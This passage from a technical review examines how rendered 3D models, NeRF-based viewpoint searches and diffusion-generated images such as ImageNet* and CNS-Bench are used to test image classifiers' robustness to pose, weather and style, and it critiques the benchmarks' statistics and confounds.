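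v′ = R_yaw · R_pitch · R_roll · v + T

Yaw turns an upright object about its vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways. The lights and the background are separate inputs, so researchers can keep them fixed while the object turns.

For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, each from a different ImageNet class found in traffic, such as "school bus" or "traffic light". They rendered them against a plain background in ImageNet's average colour and tested Inception-v3, a standard classifier of the time. It recognised 83.23% of upright views from 12 yaw angles and three distances. When the researchers chose the position, distance and all three rotation angles at random, the median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

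The upright views are a good control because they use the same 3D models, renderer and background as the random poses. The look of the renders therefore can't explain most of the loss. The random poses also put some objects far from the camera or at the edge of the frame, so rotation isn't the only cause. The correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera.

Alcorn and colleagues also varied one parameter at a time. For each object, they took 100 poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and gave one parameter 100 new random values. The median failure rate was 69% for yaw, 83% for pitch and 81% for roll. It was also 81% for distance, which confirms that distance contributes a lot to the 3.09% result.

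The smallest rotations that caused an error were typically between 8° and 10°. Each is the smallest found in 100 random trials, so a failure was usually close by, but most 8° rotations may not cause one. The starting poses may also have been unusually sensitive to rotation. They came from the random sample, in which the classifier seldom succeeded, so many were probably at the edge of a small range of poses that it classified correctly. The classifier may tolerate much larger rotations from an ordinary front view of a school bus.

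Alcorn and colleagues report that 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled AlexNet. This overlap is little evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, and its errors would therefore overlap with almost all of any other model's.

Training AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects reduced its error rate on them to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven objects it had not seen in training was still 89.2%. The model had mostly learned what the 30 training objects look like from every side, which helped little with new objects.

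### What an average over poses hides

Average accuracy doesn't show which poses a classifier fails on. Suppose a researcher renders 20 different benches at six yaw angles and five pitch angles, making 600 pictures. Positive pitch shows the seat from above, negative pitch shows its underside, and a yaw of 180° shows the bench from behind. The table gives made-up accuracies for a classifier, in per cent.

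| Pitch | Yaw 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 85 | 85 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| 30° | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| 0° | 95 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| −30° | 90 | 85 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 85 |
| −60° | 85 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 80 |

The classifier averages 73% across the 30 cells, but it scores 87.7% on 24 of them and 14.2% on the other six, which all show the bench from below and behind. With only 20 pictures per cell, chance could explain a dip to 70% in a single cell, but not six neighbouring cells below 25%.

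Changing one angle at a time would miss this region, because the failures appear only when yaw and pitch both change. The average is 91.7% across all yaw angles at a pitch of 0°, and 90% across all pitch angles at a yaw of 0°.

The average also depends on how much weight each pose gets. A camera on a lamp post never sees benches from below, so the relevant score is the classifier's 88.9% on the top three rows. For a robot that works under benches, the bottom two rows matter most. Alcorn and colleagues gave an upside-down school bus the same weight as an upright one, so their 3.09% doesn't measure how often a classifier would fail on real roads.

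### More classes and more factors: PUG and 3DB

Researchers at Meta and in Montreal used the Unreal game engine to make *PUG* (2023), a family of rendered datasets. Its ImageNet set has 88,328 images of 724 3D objects in 151 classes. They changed one factor at a time, choosing from 64 backgrounds, 18 object orientations, 18 camera orientations and several sizes, textures and light levels, which gives 122 images per object. Rendering every combination would take about 9 million images per object, or more than 100 days on one graphics card at the reported speed of about one second per image. Changing one factor at a time avoids this, but the set can't reveal a failure that needs two changes at once, like the one with the benches.

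The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for four of the 11 models. The last three columns are averages over the values of one angle.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Object yaw | Object pitch | Object roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 23.6 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet-21k | 84.3 | 38.0 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 34.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 29.0 | 26.4 |

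The gap in accuracy between the photographs and the renders doesn't measure sensitivity to pose. ResNet-50 scored only 35.7% on the images in which size varied, so most of its drop in accuracy probably comes from something all the renders share, such as the 3D models or the default scene. The main results don't include accuracy on unchanged renders, which would have served as a reference.

Comparing the angles with each other is safer. All 11 models were 13 to 23 points less accurate when the object's pitch varied than when its yaw varied. This fits the way people take photographs, since they often walk around a car but seldom see one tipped on end. Tipping the camera did less harm than tipping the object: ResNet-50 scored 33.1% when the camera was tipped and 23.6% when the object was. If the angles were similar, part of the loss for tipped objects may come from how odd they look in the scene,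 as with the rotated animals in ImageNet-E.

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers vary several factors together using the free renderer Blender. Leclerc and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on 3D models from 16 ImageNet classes. The classifier usually recognised an orange at double size, for example, but failed when the orange appeared at that size in a particular sunlit mountain scene. Changing the scene also changes the light on the object, because the program takes its lighting from the background. This makes the pictures look more natural, but a failure could then come from the light rather than the scenery.

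The program also records which parts of an object's surface are visible in each picture, so Leclerc and colleagues could calculate ResNet-18's accuracy for views that show a given part, such as the rim or handle of a mug. Accuracy was lower when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the researchers rendered mugs holding different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. At only 20.7% of the viewpoints, the classifier gave the same answer for every mixture. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, which suggests that the lower accuracy was partly due to the mug being empty.

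A low score can also come from a poor 3D model rather than a weakness in the classifier. ResNet-18 recognised Leclerc and colleagues' bowl in only 17.5% of renders that showed it in an easy pose on a white background, compared with 84% of ImageNet's bowl photographs. A low score for that bowl at a strange angle would be hard to interpret without the easy-pose score for comparison.

Leclerc and colleagues also checked their renders against real photographs. They built a 3D copy of a studio and, for each of several objects, chose five renders that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it got wrong. They then recreated these scenes in the real studio and photographed them. The classifier was right on both pictures or wrong on both in 85% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as hammers, whose reflections are hard to copy. The result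 is evidence that failures on renders of a carefully modelled room tend to carry over to photographs, but it doesn't show how often such scenes occur.

A test image can be unfair even when the object's pose is known exactly. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) distinguishes uncommon viewpoints from accidental ones, which hide the object's structure. A painting seen edge-on, for example, is a thin strip that nobody could be expected to recognise. Alcorn and colleagues themselves consider classifying an object from an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. A human score for each cell of the bench grid would show which failures are due to the classifier and which are due to the view.

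### Searching for bad viewpoints

A grid becomes expensive as parameters are added, since ten values for each of six parameters already give a million views. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, search for the views that cause errors instead. They also replace the mesh with a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a small network that learns an object's appearance from pictures with known camera positions. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network returns a colour c and a density τ. The colour of a pixel is a weighted sum over points along the line from the camera through that pixel:

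C = Σᵢ Tᵢ · (1 − exp(−τᵢδᵢ)) · cᵢ, where Tᵢ = exp(−Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ τⱼδⱼ)

Here δ is the distance between neighbouring points, and Tᵢ is the share of light from point i that gets past the points in front of it.

A viewpoint v consists of three rotations and three shifts of the camera. The search looks for a whole distribution p of viewpoints on which the classifier f does badly, by maximising

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ · H(p)

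R(v) is the rendered picture, L is the classifier's loss for the correct class y, and H is the entropy of p, which is higher when p is more spread out. Without the entropy term, p could narrow to a single viewpoint that would be hard to match with a real camera. In each of 100 rounds, the program renders 50 viewpoints drawn from p and shifts p towards those with the highest loss.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 100 synthetic objects. ResNet-50 misclassified about 19% of the pictures used to train the NeRFs, 54% of views from random viewpoints within the search limits, and 89% of views drawn from the optimised distributions. The 54% figure estimates the average failure rate over the permitted range. The 89% figure is evidence that most objects have a region of viewpoints where the classifier often fails, but it doesn't measure the size of that region.

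Artifacts in the NeRF may cause some of these errors. At the centre of each optimised distribution, ResNet-50 failed on 98 of the 100 NeRF pictures and on 91 pictures of the original objects from the same viewpoints, so most of the failures are due to the viewpoint. Comparing with the original objects is as important as a reconstruction control is for edited photographs, because a search for high loss will find flaws in the rendering as readily as weaknesses in the classifier.

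The search can also stop before it finds every failure region. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that *ViewFool* fits a single bell-shaped distribution, which can't cover several separate regions. If the classifier also failed on the benches when they were seen from directly above, one run might find only one of the two regions. Dong and colleagues used ViewFool to build a benchmark, ImageNet-V, on which 40 classifiers lost significant accuracy. As with ImageNet-D, those losses partly reflect how the images were chosen.

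### Diffusion models guided by 3D shapes

Ma and colleagues combine a renderer's control with a diffusion model's realism. Their program renders a 3D model from a chosen viewpoint and reduces the picture to an edge map, a line drawing of its outlines. ControlNet, an extra network attached to Stable Diffusion, turns the edge map into features and adds them to Stable Diffusion's own features at each denoising step. A text prompt determines the colours and the background. One 3D model of a car can be used to generate images of many different cars, all facing the same way.

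They made these images to train classifiers and pose estimators, but the method could also produce a test set. The main obstacle is that the generated images don't always match the inputs. Human evaluators judged about 75% of the images consistent with both the text and the edge map, and the failures included many uncommon viewpoints, such as cars from below and guitars from the side. Edge maps may be part of the problem because they don't show which surfaces are nearer, so the generator can turn an ambiguous outline into a more common view of the object. Depth maps do show distance, but Ma and colleagues got less realistic images from them.

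When a generator draws objects in the wrong pose, a classifier can look better than it is, whereas wrong class labels usually lower its score. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of cars seen from the side and 30% of cars seen from below. If the generator draws a side view in 40% of the pictures that should show the car from below, the measured accuracy for views from below is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 90 = 54%.

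Automatic filters might not solve this. Ma and colleagues trained a pose estimator on some of the generated images and used it to reject any of the rest whose pose looked wrong. The filter rejected some good images, which they attribute partly to the limits of current pose estimators. If pose estimators are least accurate at unusual angles, the filter will remove the images that are most useful for testing viewpoint.

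In *AC3S*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) address the loss of realism that comes with strong control. They multiply ControlNet's features by a factor λ before adding them to the diffusion model's features. When λ is below 0.3, the object almost never follows the edge map. As λ increases, the object abruptly takes the right pose at some threshold, while the picture gradually gets worse, with simpler textures and duller backgrounds. They therefore train a small network to predict the lowest λ that still enforces the pose. They generated a million images covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but excluded implausible viewpoints.

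The best λ varies between classes and even between random seeds, which could confound a test set. If unusual views need a higher λ, they will also have plainer textures, and a classifier may fail on them because of the textures rather than the viewpoint. Comparing usual and unusual views made with the same λ would remove much of the difference in texture.

Other diffusion models take a photograph and generate the same object from a new angle. *Controllable Generation with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes one of them, Zero-1-to-3, among methods for building 3D objects from images. This requires no 3D model, but the generator has to fill in the far side of the object, which the photograph doesn't show.

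Common similarity scores don't distinguish generated images that show the correct viewpoint from those that don't. In *Appreciate the View* (2025), the average CLIP score was 0.89 for correct views and 0.96 for incorrect ones, so keeping the highest-scoring images would tend to select the wrong views. A simple classifier trained on a diffusion model's internal features separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for CLIP features.

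### Which claims about pose each method supports

The methods trade control against realism and range. The numbers of classes come from the studies above.

| Method | Control of pose | Realism | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered 3D models | Exact | Depends on the models and scene | 16 to 151 |
| NeRF | Exact camera position, some artifacts | Close to the source pictures | Limited by the objects captured (100 in *ViewFool*) |
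| Diffusion with edge maps | Approximate, weak at unusual angles | Often photographic | Up to 1,000 |
| Diffusion with text alone | Loose | Often photographic | Any the generator can draw |

A renderer is best for testing claims about angles, such as that a classifier fails on a particular bench beyond a pitch of −30°. Extending the claim to benches in general requires many bench models, but *PUG* averages fewer than five objects per class. A NeRF search can find viewpoints from which a classifier misidentifies a captured object, but estimating how common they are requires random or evenly spaced views.

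Diffusion with edge maps suits broader comparisons, such as front views against side views across hundreds of classes, if people check a sample of the angles. With text prompts alone, a researcher can only test images that people agree show the object "from below", and can't tie the result to an angle in degrees.

Researchers can also check results from renderers and diffusion models against each other. The researcher with the bench grid could turn the same 600 renders into edge maps, use a diffusion model to generate a photographic image from each, and discard images with the wrong pose. If accuracy collapsed in the same six cells, the computer-graphics look of the renders would probably not be the cause. If it collapsed only on the renders, the researcher could next examine the 3D benches, starting with how realistic they look from underneath.

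## Generation matched to the training data: ImageNet* and CNS-Bench

The objects that an image generator usually produces for a class name may differ from those in the classifier's training photographs. This difference can lower accuracy even before the researcher requests anything unusual, as a poor 3D model can. The test then measures the combined effects of this difference and the requested change.

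Matching the generator to the training data can greatly change a classifier's measured accuracy. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on generated pictures of plates in grass. Its accuracy was 2% on pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". They then adjusted the generator to draw plates like the ones in ImageNet. Accuracy was 90% on plain pictures of these plates and 75% when the plates were in grass, so the grass lowered accuracy by 15 points.

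Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion's plates are almost always empty, even when the prompt is only "a photo of a plate". Vendrow and colleagues therefore used the adjusted generator to make pictures of empty plates. Accuracy fell by 84 points to 6%, so emptiness alone is enough to explain the original failure. They also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, and report that these photographs confirmed emptiness as the cause. They show the classifier's answer to each photograph but give no accuracy, so this check supports their explanation without measuring the size of the effect.

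A reference set from the same unadjusted generator would have exposed the mistake but not corrected it. In further examples, the classifier did badly on Stable Diffusion's ordinary plates whatever else the prompt included. Plain plates would therefore have scored almost as low as plates in grass, and the grass would have seemed harmless because accuracy was already too low to fall much further. With the adjusted generator, accuracy starts at 90%, high enough for a 15-point drop to show.

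An empty plate is still a plate, so the classifier's errors on empty plates are real. Anyone building a robot to stack clean dishes would care far more about the 6% than about the grass. Food doesn't always help, since accuracy also fell a long way on matched pictures of plates with blueberries.

### One new word for each class

Vendrow and colleagues adjusted the generator with textual inversion, a method that Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, developed for drawing a particular object, such as somebody's own teapot. Textual inversion adds an invented word, S, to the text encoder's vocabulary and searches for a vector v that makes the generator draw the desired object. The program adds noise to photographs of the object, supplies prompts such as "a photo of S", and chooses v to minimise the average of

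‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, "a photo of S")‖²

The generator's training also minimised this error in predicting the added noise, but textual inversion keeps all the generator's weights fixed and changes only v. It is meant to capture what several photographs have in common, whereas null-text inversion, which LANCE uses, recovers a single photograph.

Gal and colleagues used three to five pictures of each object. Vendrow and colleagues ran the search for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using all of the class's training photographs. They can then put the new word for "plate" in an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a S in the grass". The word's vector can record details that few people would think to put in a prompt, such as the food on the plates, a wolf's subspecies or the columns of an arch bridge. The method also works for classes whose names are little use in a prompt. For example, the search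 for the aircraft type E-170 began from the vector for "airplane".

Vendrow and colleagues define a dataset interface as a tool that takes a dataset and a requested change, and returns images that resemble the dataset except for that change. ImageNet* is their interface for ImageNet.

Gal and colleagues found that the learned word may capture the general character of an object but miss its exact shape. They also found that vectors far from those of real words reproduce the object more faithfully but make the picture respond less to the rest of the prompt. A test could therefore understate the drop in accuracy. If the word for "plate" also adds a dining table, the prompt may produce a laid table on a lawn, which keeps most of the classifier's familiar cues. The true effect of grass would then be larger than 15 points. Vendrow and colleagues use CLIP to remove pictures that lack the requested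 change, but a picture with some grass around a table could still pass.

### Lighting and backgrounds

The ImageNet* benchmark combines the class words with 23 changes. Six change the location (grass, beach, forest, water, road and rocks), three the weather, four the lighting and five the object's colour. Two add a person or a flower, and three turn the photograph into an oil painting, a pencil sketch or embroidery.

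For each change, Vendrow and colleagues average a model's accuracy over the classes that still have at least five pictures after filtering, and compare it with the model's accuracy on plain generated pictures of the same classes. Each class counts equally in both averages, which avoids the shift in class mix that could have distorted LANCE's results. But changes that create rare combinations lose more classes to filtering, so two changes may be tested on different sets of classes.

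They describe each change by two numbers. The absolute impact is the accuracy drop averaged over all the models. The slope is b in the straight line that best fits the models' scores:

accuracy on changed pictures ≈ a + b · accuracy on plain pictures

Two changes can have the same impact but different slopes. Suppose a weak model scores 70% on plain pictures and a strong one scores 90%. In water they score 60% and 80%, and under studio lighting they score 65% and 75%. The average drop is 10 points in both cases, but the slope is 1 for water, where the strong model keeps its 20-point lead, and 0.5 for studio lighting, where its lead shrinks to 10 points.

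Vendrow and colleagues found that the real "in the water" and "studio lighting" pictures had similar impacts, but the slope was higher for water. Changes of lighting generally had lower slopes than changes of background, with colours and other attributes in between. Choosing a model for its ImageNet accuracy should therefore help more with unfamiliar backgrounds than with unfamiliar lighting.

The slope compares many different models, so it can't predict what happens when someone improves one of them. Wrong labels reduce the slope. If a tenth of the studio pictures show lamps and no object, every model's score shrinks by a tenth and a slope of 1 becomes 0.9. Half the pictures would need wrong labels to bring the slope down to 0.5, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain a large difference.

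### Snow by degrees

A prompt either mentions snow or doesn't, but real snow ranges from a few flakes to a blizzard. *Control+Shift* (2024) had already used a diffusion model to generate shifts of increasing intensity, for the small images of CIFAR-10 and for ten ImageNet classes. Many classifiers became much less accurate even though the images did not look drastically different. The shifts come from changes in the generator's latent space, so they don't correspond to named conditions such as snow.

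CNS-Bench, which Dünkel and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, has a scale for each named condition. It uses textual inversion to match the plain pictures to ImageNet and then adds the snow with an adapter. The adapter is a LoRA correction like the one in LANCE's caption editor, applied here to the image generator. If θ stands for the generator's original weights and θ_LoRA for the correction, the weights in use are

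θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

At s = 0 the generator is unchanged, and a larger s should give more snow.

The training method comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*. To make a slider for age, they would start from a neutral phrase c ("person") and two opposites, c₊ ("old person") and c₋ ("young person"). They train the correction so that the adjusted network, given only the neutral phrase, predicts

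ε̂(c) + η · (ε̂(c₊) − ε̂(c₋))

The difference in brackets is the direction that moves the picture towards "old" and away from "young", and η sets how far to follow it. Once the correction has learned this direction, changing s makes the edit stronger or weaker without more training. The sliders also seem to disturb the rest of the picture less than prompt-to-prompt editing. A slider for rust moved pictures about as far towards the description of rust as prompt-to-prompt did, but changed them much less overall (0.09 compared with 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference).

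Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate adapter for every pair of class and shift, using phrases such as "golden retriever" and "golden retriever in heavy snow". The training formula in their paper adds the predictions for the two phrases, which would roughly double the predicted noise. But they describe the adapter as learning the direction between the phrases, so their code probably subtracts one prediction from the other, as Gandikota and colleagues' does. The 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours to train, compared with 350 to generate the images. *FreeSliders* (2025) proposes sliders that need no training, which could remove most of this computing time.

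The generator runs for 100 steps, and the adapter is active only in the last 75. The first 25 steps fix the layout, so a dog generated from the same random seed stays in roughly the same place as the snow increases. This lets researchers compare a picture with its own snow-free version, which the ImageNet* prompts don't allow. However, the fixed layout also prevents the adapter from easily making changes that need a new one.

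The benchmark has 14 shifts. Eight are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six are weather or air conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). For each shift and each of 100 ImageNet classes, Dünkel and colleagues generated 50 series of six pictures, with s rising from 0 to 2.5. Automatic filters left 192,168 of the 420,000 pictures. A series was kept only if all six of its pictures were valid, so every value of s has the same number of pictures (32,028) and the same mix of classes. But this rule probably removes many series in which the strongest shift damaged the object, which would make the remaining pictures easier.

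The scale has no physical unit, and 1.5 for snow is not the same amount of change as 1.5 for cartoons. Low values often have no visible effect. When Dünkel and colleagues asked people whether they could clearly identify the shift, they said yes for 24% of pictures at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. The shift as measured by CLIP rose in only 73% of the steps from one scale to the next. Most classifiers lose about 1 point at scale 1, but this is weak evidence that they tolerate light snow, since most of the pictures show no obvious snow.

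### The scale at which a classifier first fails

Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point of a picture as the smallest scale at which a classifier f stops giving the correct class c:

s = min{S : f(X(S)) ≠ c}

X(S) is the picture at scale S. If a classifier recognises a school bus at scales 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5, although the answer may have changed anywhere between 1 and 1.5. It remains 1.5 even if the classifier recognises the bus again at scale 2.

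Averages can hide large differences in failure points. The table shows invented results for two models on 100 series of pictures, assuming that neither model recovers after it first fails.

| Scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first failures | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Model A, accuracy (%) | 100 | 92 | 84 | 76 | 68 | 60 |
| Model B, first failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
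| Model B, accuracy (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Both models have 60% accuracy at the largest scale, and both lose an average of 24 points over the five shifted scales. But B is 16 points ahead at scale 1 and 16 points behind at 1.5. B is therefore the better choice for cameras used only in light snow, which a benchmark that reports only the average would not show.

In CNS-Bench, failures on snow accumulated gradually, as for model A, while most failures on cartoons occurred around 1.5, as for model B. The pattern can also depend on the classifier. On paintings, failures increased steadily for DeiT3, a vision transformer with a modern training recipe, but jumped at 1.5 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

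A curve can be gradual even if the classifier fails on each picture as soon as snow appears in it, because snow becomes visible at different scales in different pictures. Plotting failures against how much snow people see, instead of against s, would show whether the classifier copes with moderate snow.

### Which classifiers lost least

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and summarise each with a relative corruption error. For one shift, it is

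Σₛ (E(s) − E(0)) / Σₛ (E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(0))

where E(s) is the error rate at scale s. The final figure is the average over the 14 shifts. Unlike the ImageNet-C score that compares total errors with AlexNet's, this one counts only the errors that the shift adds. A value of 0.5 means that the model gains half as many errors as AlexNet. All the models in the table trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

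| Model | Relative corruption error | Accuracy at scale 0 (%) | Accuracy at scale 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.926 | 87 | 69 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.790 | 89 | 73 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.686 | 93 | 79 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 0.610 | 91 | 79 |
| VMamba | 0.574 | 91 | 80 |
| ViT-B/16 with MAE | 0.732 | 92 | 78 |
| ViT-B/16 with MoCo v3 | 0.669 | 92 | 79 |

VMamba, a state-space model that reads an image as a sequence of patches, did best of the five architectures in the first rows. Dünkel and colleagues also rank DeiT3 above ConvNeXt, although ConvNeXt was at least as accurate at every scale. DeiT3 has the better relative score because its accuracy started lower and fell less. When Dünkel and colleagues corrected for accuracy on unshifted pictures, ConvNeXt ranked above DeiT3. The relative score can therefore mislead someone choosing a classifier for snowy roads, who wants the most correct answers.

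The last two models in the table used self-supervised pretraining, which means they learned from unlabelled pictures before training on the labels. A third self-supervised method, DINO, scored 0.636. The same network scored 0.926 with ordinary supervised training and 0.722 with supervised pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k collection. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining improves robustness more than additional labelled data does.

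The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. MAE's score is slightly worse than the score for extra labelled data, and the appendix lists 0.676 for what appears to be the same DINO model, which would put it behind MoCo v3. The supervised baseline is also unusually weak. DeiT3-B/16, a nearly identical network also trained with labels on ImageNet alone, scores 0.610, which is better than all three self-supervised models. The training recipe seems to matter at least as much as whether the first stage uses labels.

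Larger models mostly did better. From smallest to largest, the five sizes of DeiT3 scored 0.747, 0.758, 0.610, 0.574 and 0.582, where lower is better. But larger models are also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When Dünkel and colleagues controlled for accuracy on unshifted images, they found a correlation of −0.358 between DeiT3 model size and accuracy on shifted images. They attribute the gains to better general accuracy, not to the number of parameters.

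CLIP ViT-L/14 and a large version of DINOv2, another self-supervised model, have some of the lowest scores in the study, at 0.228 and 0.349. Both families learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains, which may well explain their lead. But the filters that selected the test pictures also use CLIP and DINOv2, so they probably kept pictures that these models easily match to their class. The selection may therefore favour models related to CLIP, whereas in ImageNet-D it worked against them.

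The ranking of the models also changed with the severity of the shift. On paintings, the plain ViT lost less accuracy than the other architectures at a low scale and more at high scales. Dünkel and colleagues count two models as different when the intervals of one standard error around their scores don't overlap. If the scores were independent, two equally good models would meet this criterion by chance about one time in six. All the models were tested on the same pictures, which makes chance differences smaller, but with 14 shifts and several scales, some of the reversals will still be due to chance. The appendix shows the intervals for three shifts, and Dünkel and colleagues consider some of the ranking changes statistically stable.

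### A diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion model can also classify pictures. The program adds noise to a picture, has the network predict that noise once for each possible class, and picks the class that gives the most accurate prediction. Such a classifier has to model the whole picture, so researchers hoped it would rely less on a few convenient cues.

In CNS-Bench, a diffusion classifier trained on ImageNet did worse than ordinary classifiers on the snow and cartoon shifts. It lost 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for a supervised ViT and 5 for MAE, and the gap widened as the shift grew stronger. The diffusion classifier took about 20 minutes per picture, so the test covered only about 12,000 pictures and still used around 4,000 GPU hours.

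Other tests gave more favourable results. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy predicted by a line fitted to other models' scores. The diffusion classifier was 15 to 25 points above the line on ImageNet-A but had no such advantage on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the paper suggests that the diffusion classifier may do well there because its errors overlap less with ResNet-50's. If so, this is the same selection effect that complicates ImageNet-D.

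Selection is a less obvious explanation for a later result. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) reports that a diffusion classifier beat all but one of the ordinary classifiers in its comparison on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also finds advantages on several realistic shifts, but describes such models as needing an impractical amount of compute to run. With only two shifts, CNS-Bench can't settle whether diffusion classifiers are less robust in general, but it does show that their advantage on drawings doesn't extend to every change of style.

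### How much matching removes

Dünkel and colleagues measured how closely the learned words reproduce ImageNet. They generated 200 pictures for each of 100 classes, without any shift. Pictures generated from ordinary class names had an FID of 33.8 from the real photographs, and a ResNet-50 classified 68% of them correctly. With the learned words, the FID was 27.1 and accuracy was 74%. The paper also reports 80.2% accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's whole validation set. If these 100 classes are about as hard as the rest, the learned words closed roughly half of the accuracy gap between generated pictures and real photographs.

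This average hides variation between classes. The learned word made a huge difference for plates, but it may change almost nothing for a class that Stable Diffusion already draws in the usual way. The remaining gap could come from artifacts, pictures that don't show the class, or details that a single vector can't represent.

Filtering then raises accuracy above that on real photographs. On the finished benchmark's unshifted pictures, ResNet-50 scores 91%, and CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 87%, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet. Some of this is due to the choice of 100 classes, which Dünkel and colleagues found raises the starting accuracy but hardly affects the size of the drops. The benchmark still starts with easier pictures than ImageNet does, and a classifier with high confidence in its prediction can tolerate more snow before that prediction changes.

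Matching also corrects only what the generator associates with the class name. The words that describe the shift can still change other things in the image. CNS-Bench includes both "leopard" and "snow leopard" among its classes, and an adapter trained on the phrase "leopard in heavy snow" could make the animal's coat paler and thicker as well as adding snow. A classifier that answered "snow leopard" would count as failing in bad weather, although it had correctly responded to the change in the coat. Training a separate adapter for each class makes this error possible, and Dünkel and colleagues chose to do so partly to capture confounders that accompany a shift in the real world. Snow in real photographs comes with grey light and winter coats, so these confounders are a problem only for the claim that snow alone caused a failure.

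Gandikota and colleagues have a partial remedy, which works only for side effects that someone has already thought of. When a slider for age also altered people's apparent race, they trained it on several pairs of phrases, each naming a race along with the age, so that age was the only consistent difference between the phrases. For leopards, the phrases could mention a spotted yellow coat both with and without snow.

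The cartoon shift has a different problem, because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may fail so abruptly at scale 1.5 because they start to predict that class. A cartoon of a fox does look like a page from a comic book, so this prediction doesn't mean that the classifier can no longer recognise a fox. The plush-toy shift might cause the same problem with the class "teddy bear". Learned words for the fox can't prevent this, however well they match the photographs, because the competing class comes from the style. Dünkel and colleagues don't report how often the models predicted "comic book". If those predictions account for most of the new errors at 1.5, the sudden failure reflects ImageNet's single-label scoring more than how well classifiers recognise drawn animals.

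## Searching for failures nobody has named

Dünkel and colleagues chose snow, cartoons and 12 other shifts before they generated any test pictures, so CNS-Bench can only measure weaknesses related to those 14. In a failure search, by contrast, the researcher supplies a classifier and a class, and a program looks for a description of pictures that the classifier gets wrong unusually often, such as "a fly on a flower". The search produces a list of descriptions with their failure rates instead of a single score. These lists are a poor way to rank models because each model gets its own. An empty list may also only mean that the search was too short.

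### From misclassified flies to a caption

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built a search of this kind at DeepMind. They used two existing models, Imagen, which turns text into images, and Flamingo, which describes images in text. For flies, the search runs as follows:

1. Imagen generates pictures from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The classifier's failure rate on these pictures is the baseline.
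2. The program sorts the misclassified pictures by the classifier's wrong answer, then groups those to which a pretrained network gives similar features. This step is optional and saves computing time.
3. Flamingo describes each picture in a few short sentences. The program builds one caption for each group, repeatedly adding the sentence that makes the caption fit the group's pictures best.
4. Imagen generates new pictures from the caption, and the program measures the failure rate again.
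5. The program tries each sentence of the caption separately and drops adjectives, looking for a shorter caption that causes about as many failures.

If f(x) is the classifier's answer to picture x, a caption z describes a failure for class y when

P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y)

The left side is the failure rate on pictures generated from the caption, and the right side is the baseline. To study a specific mistake, such as classifying flies as bees, the program replaces "f(x) ≠ y" with "f(x) = bee" on both sides.

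Wiles and colleagues count only serious errors. A picture is a failure if none of the classifier's top three answers is the correct class or a close relative of it in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. For their main results, they picked three classes at random but chose by hand which mistakes to investigate, so this part of the search was not fully open-ended.

### Large ratios and low rates

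The table gives the results for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, in per cent of generated pictures.

| Prompt | All failures | Mistake studied | Rate of that mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11 | Snow leopard | 0.00022 |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64 | Snow leopard | 0.0032 |
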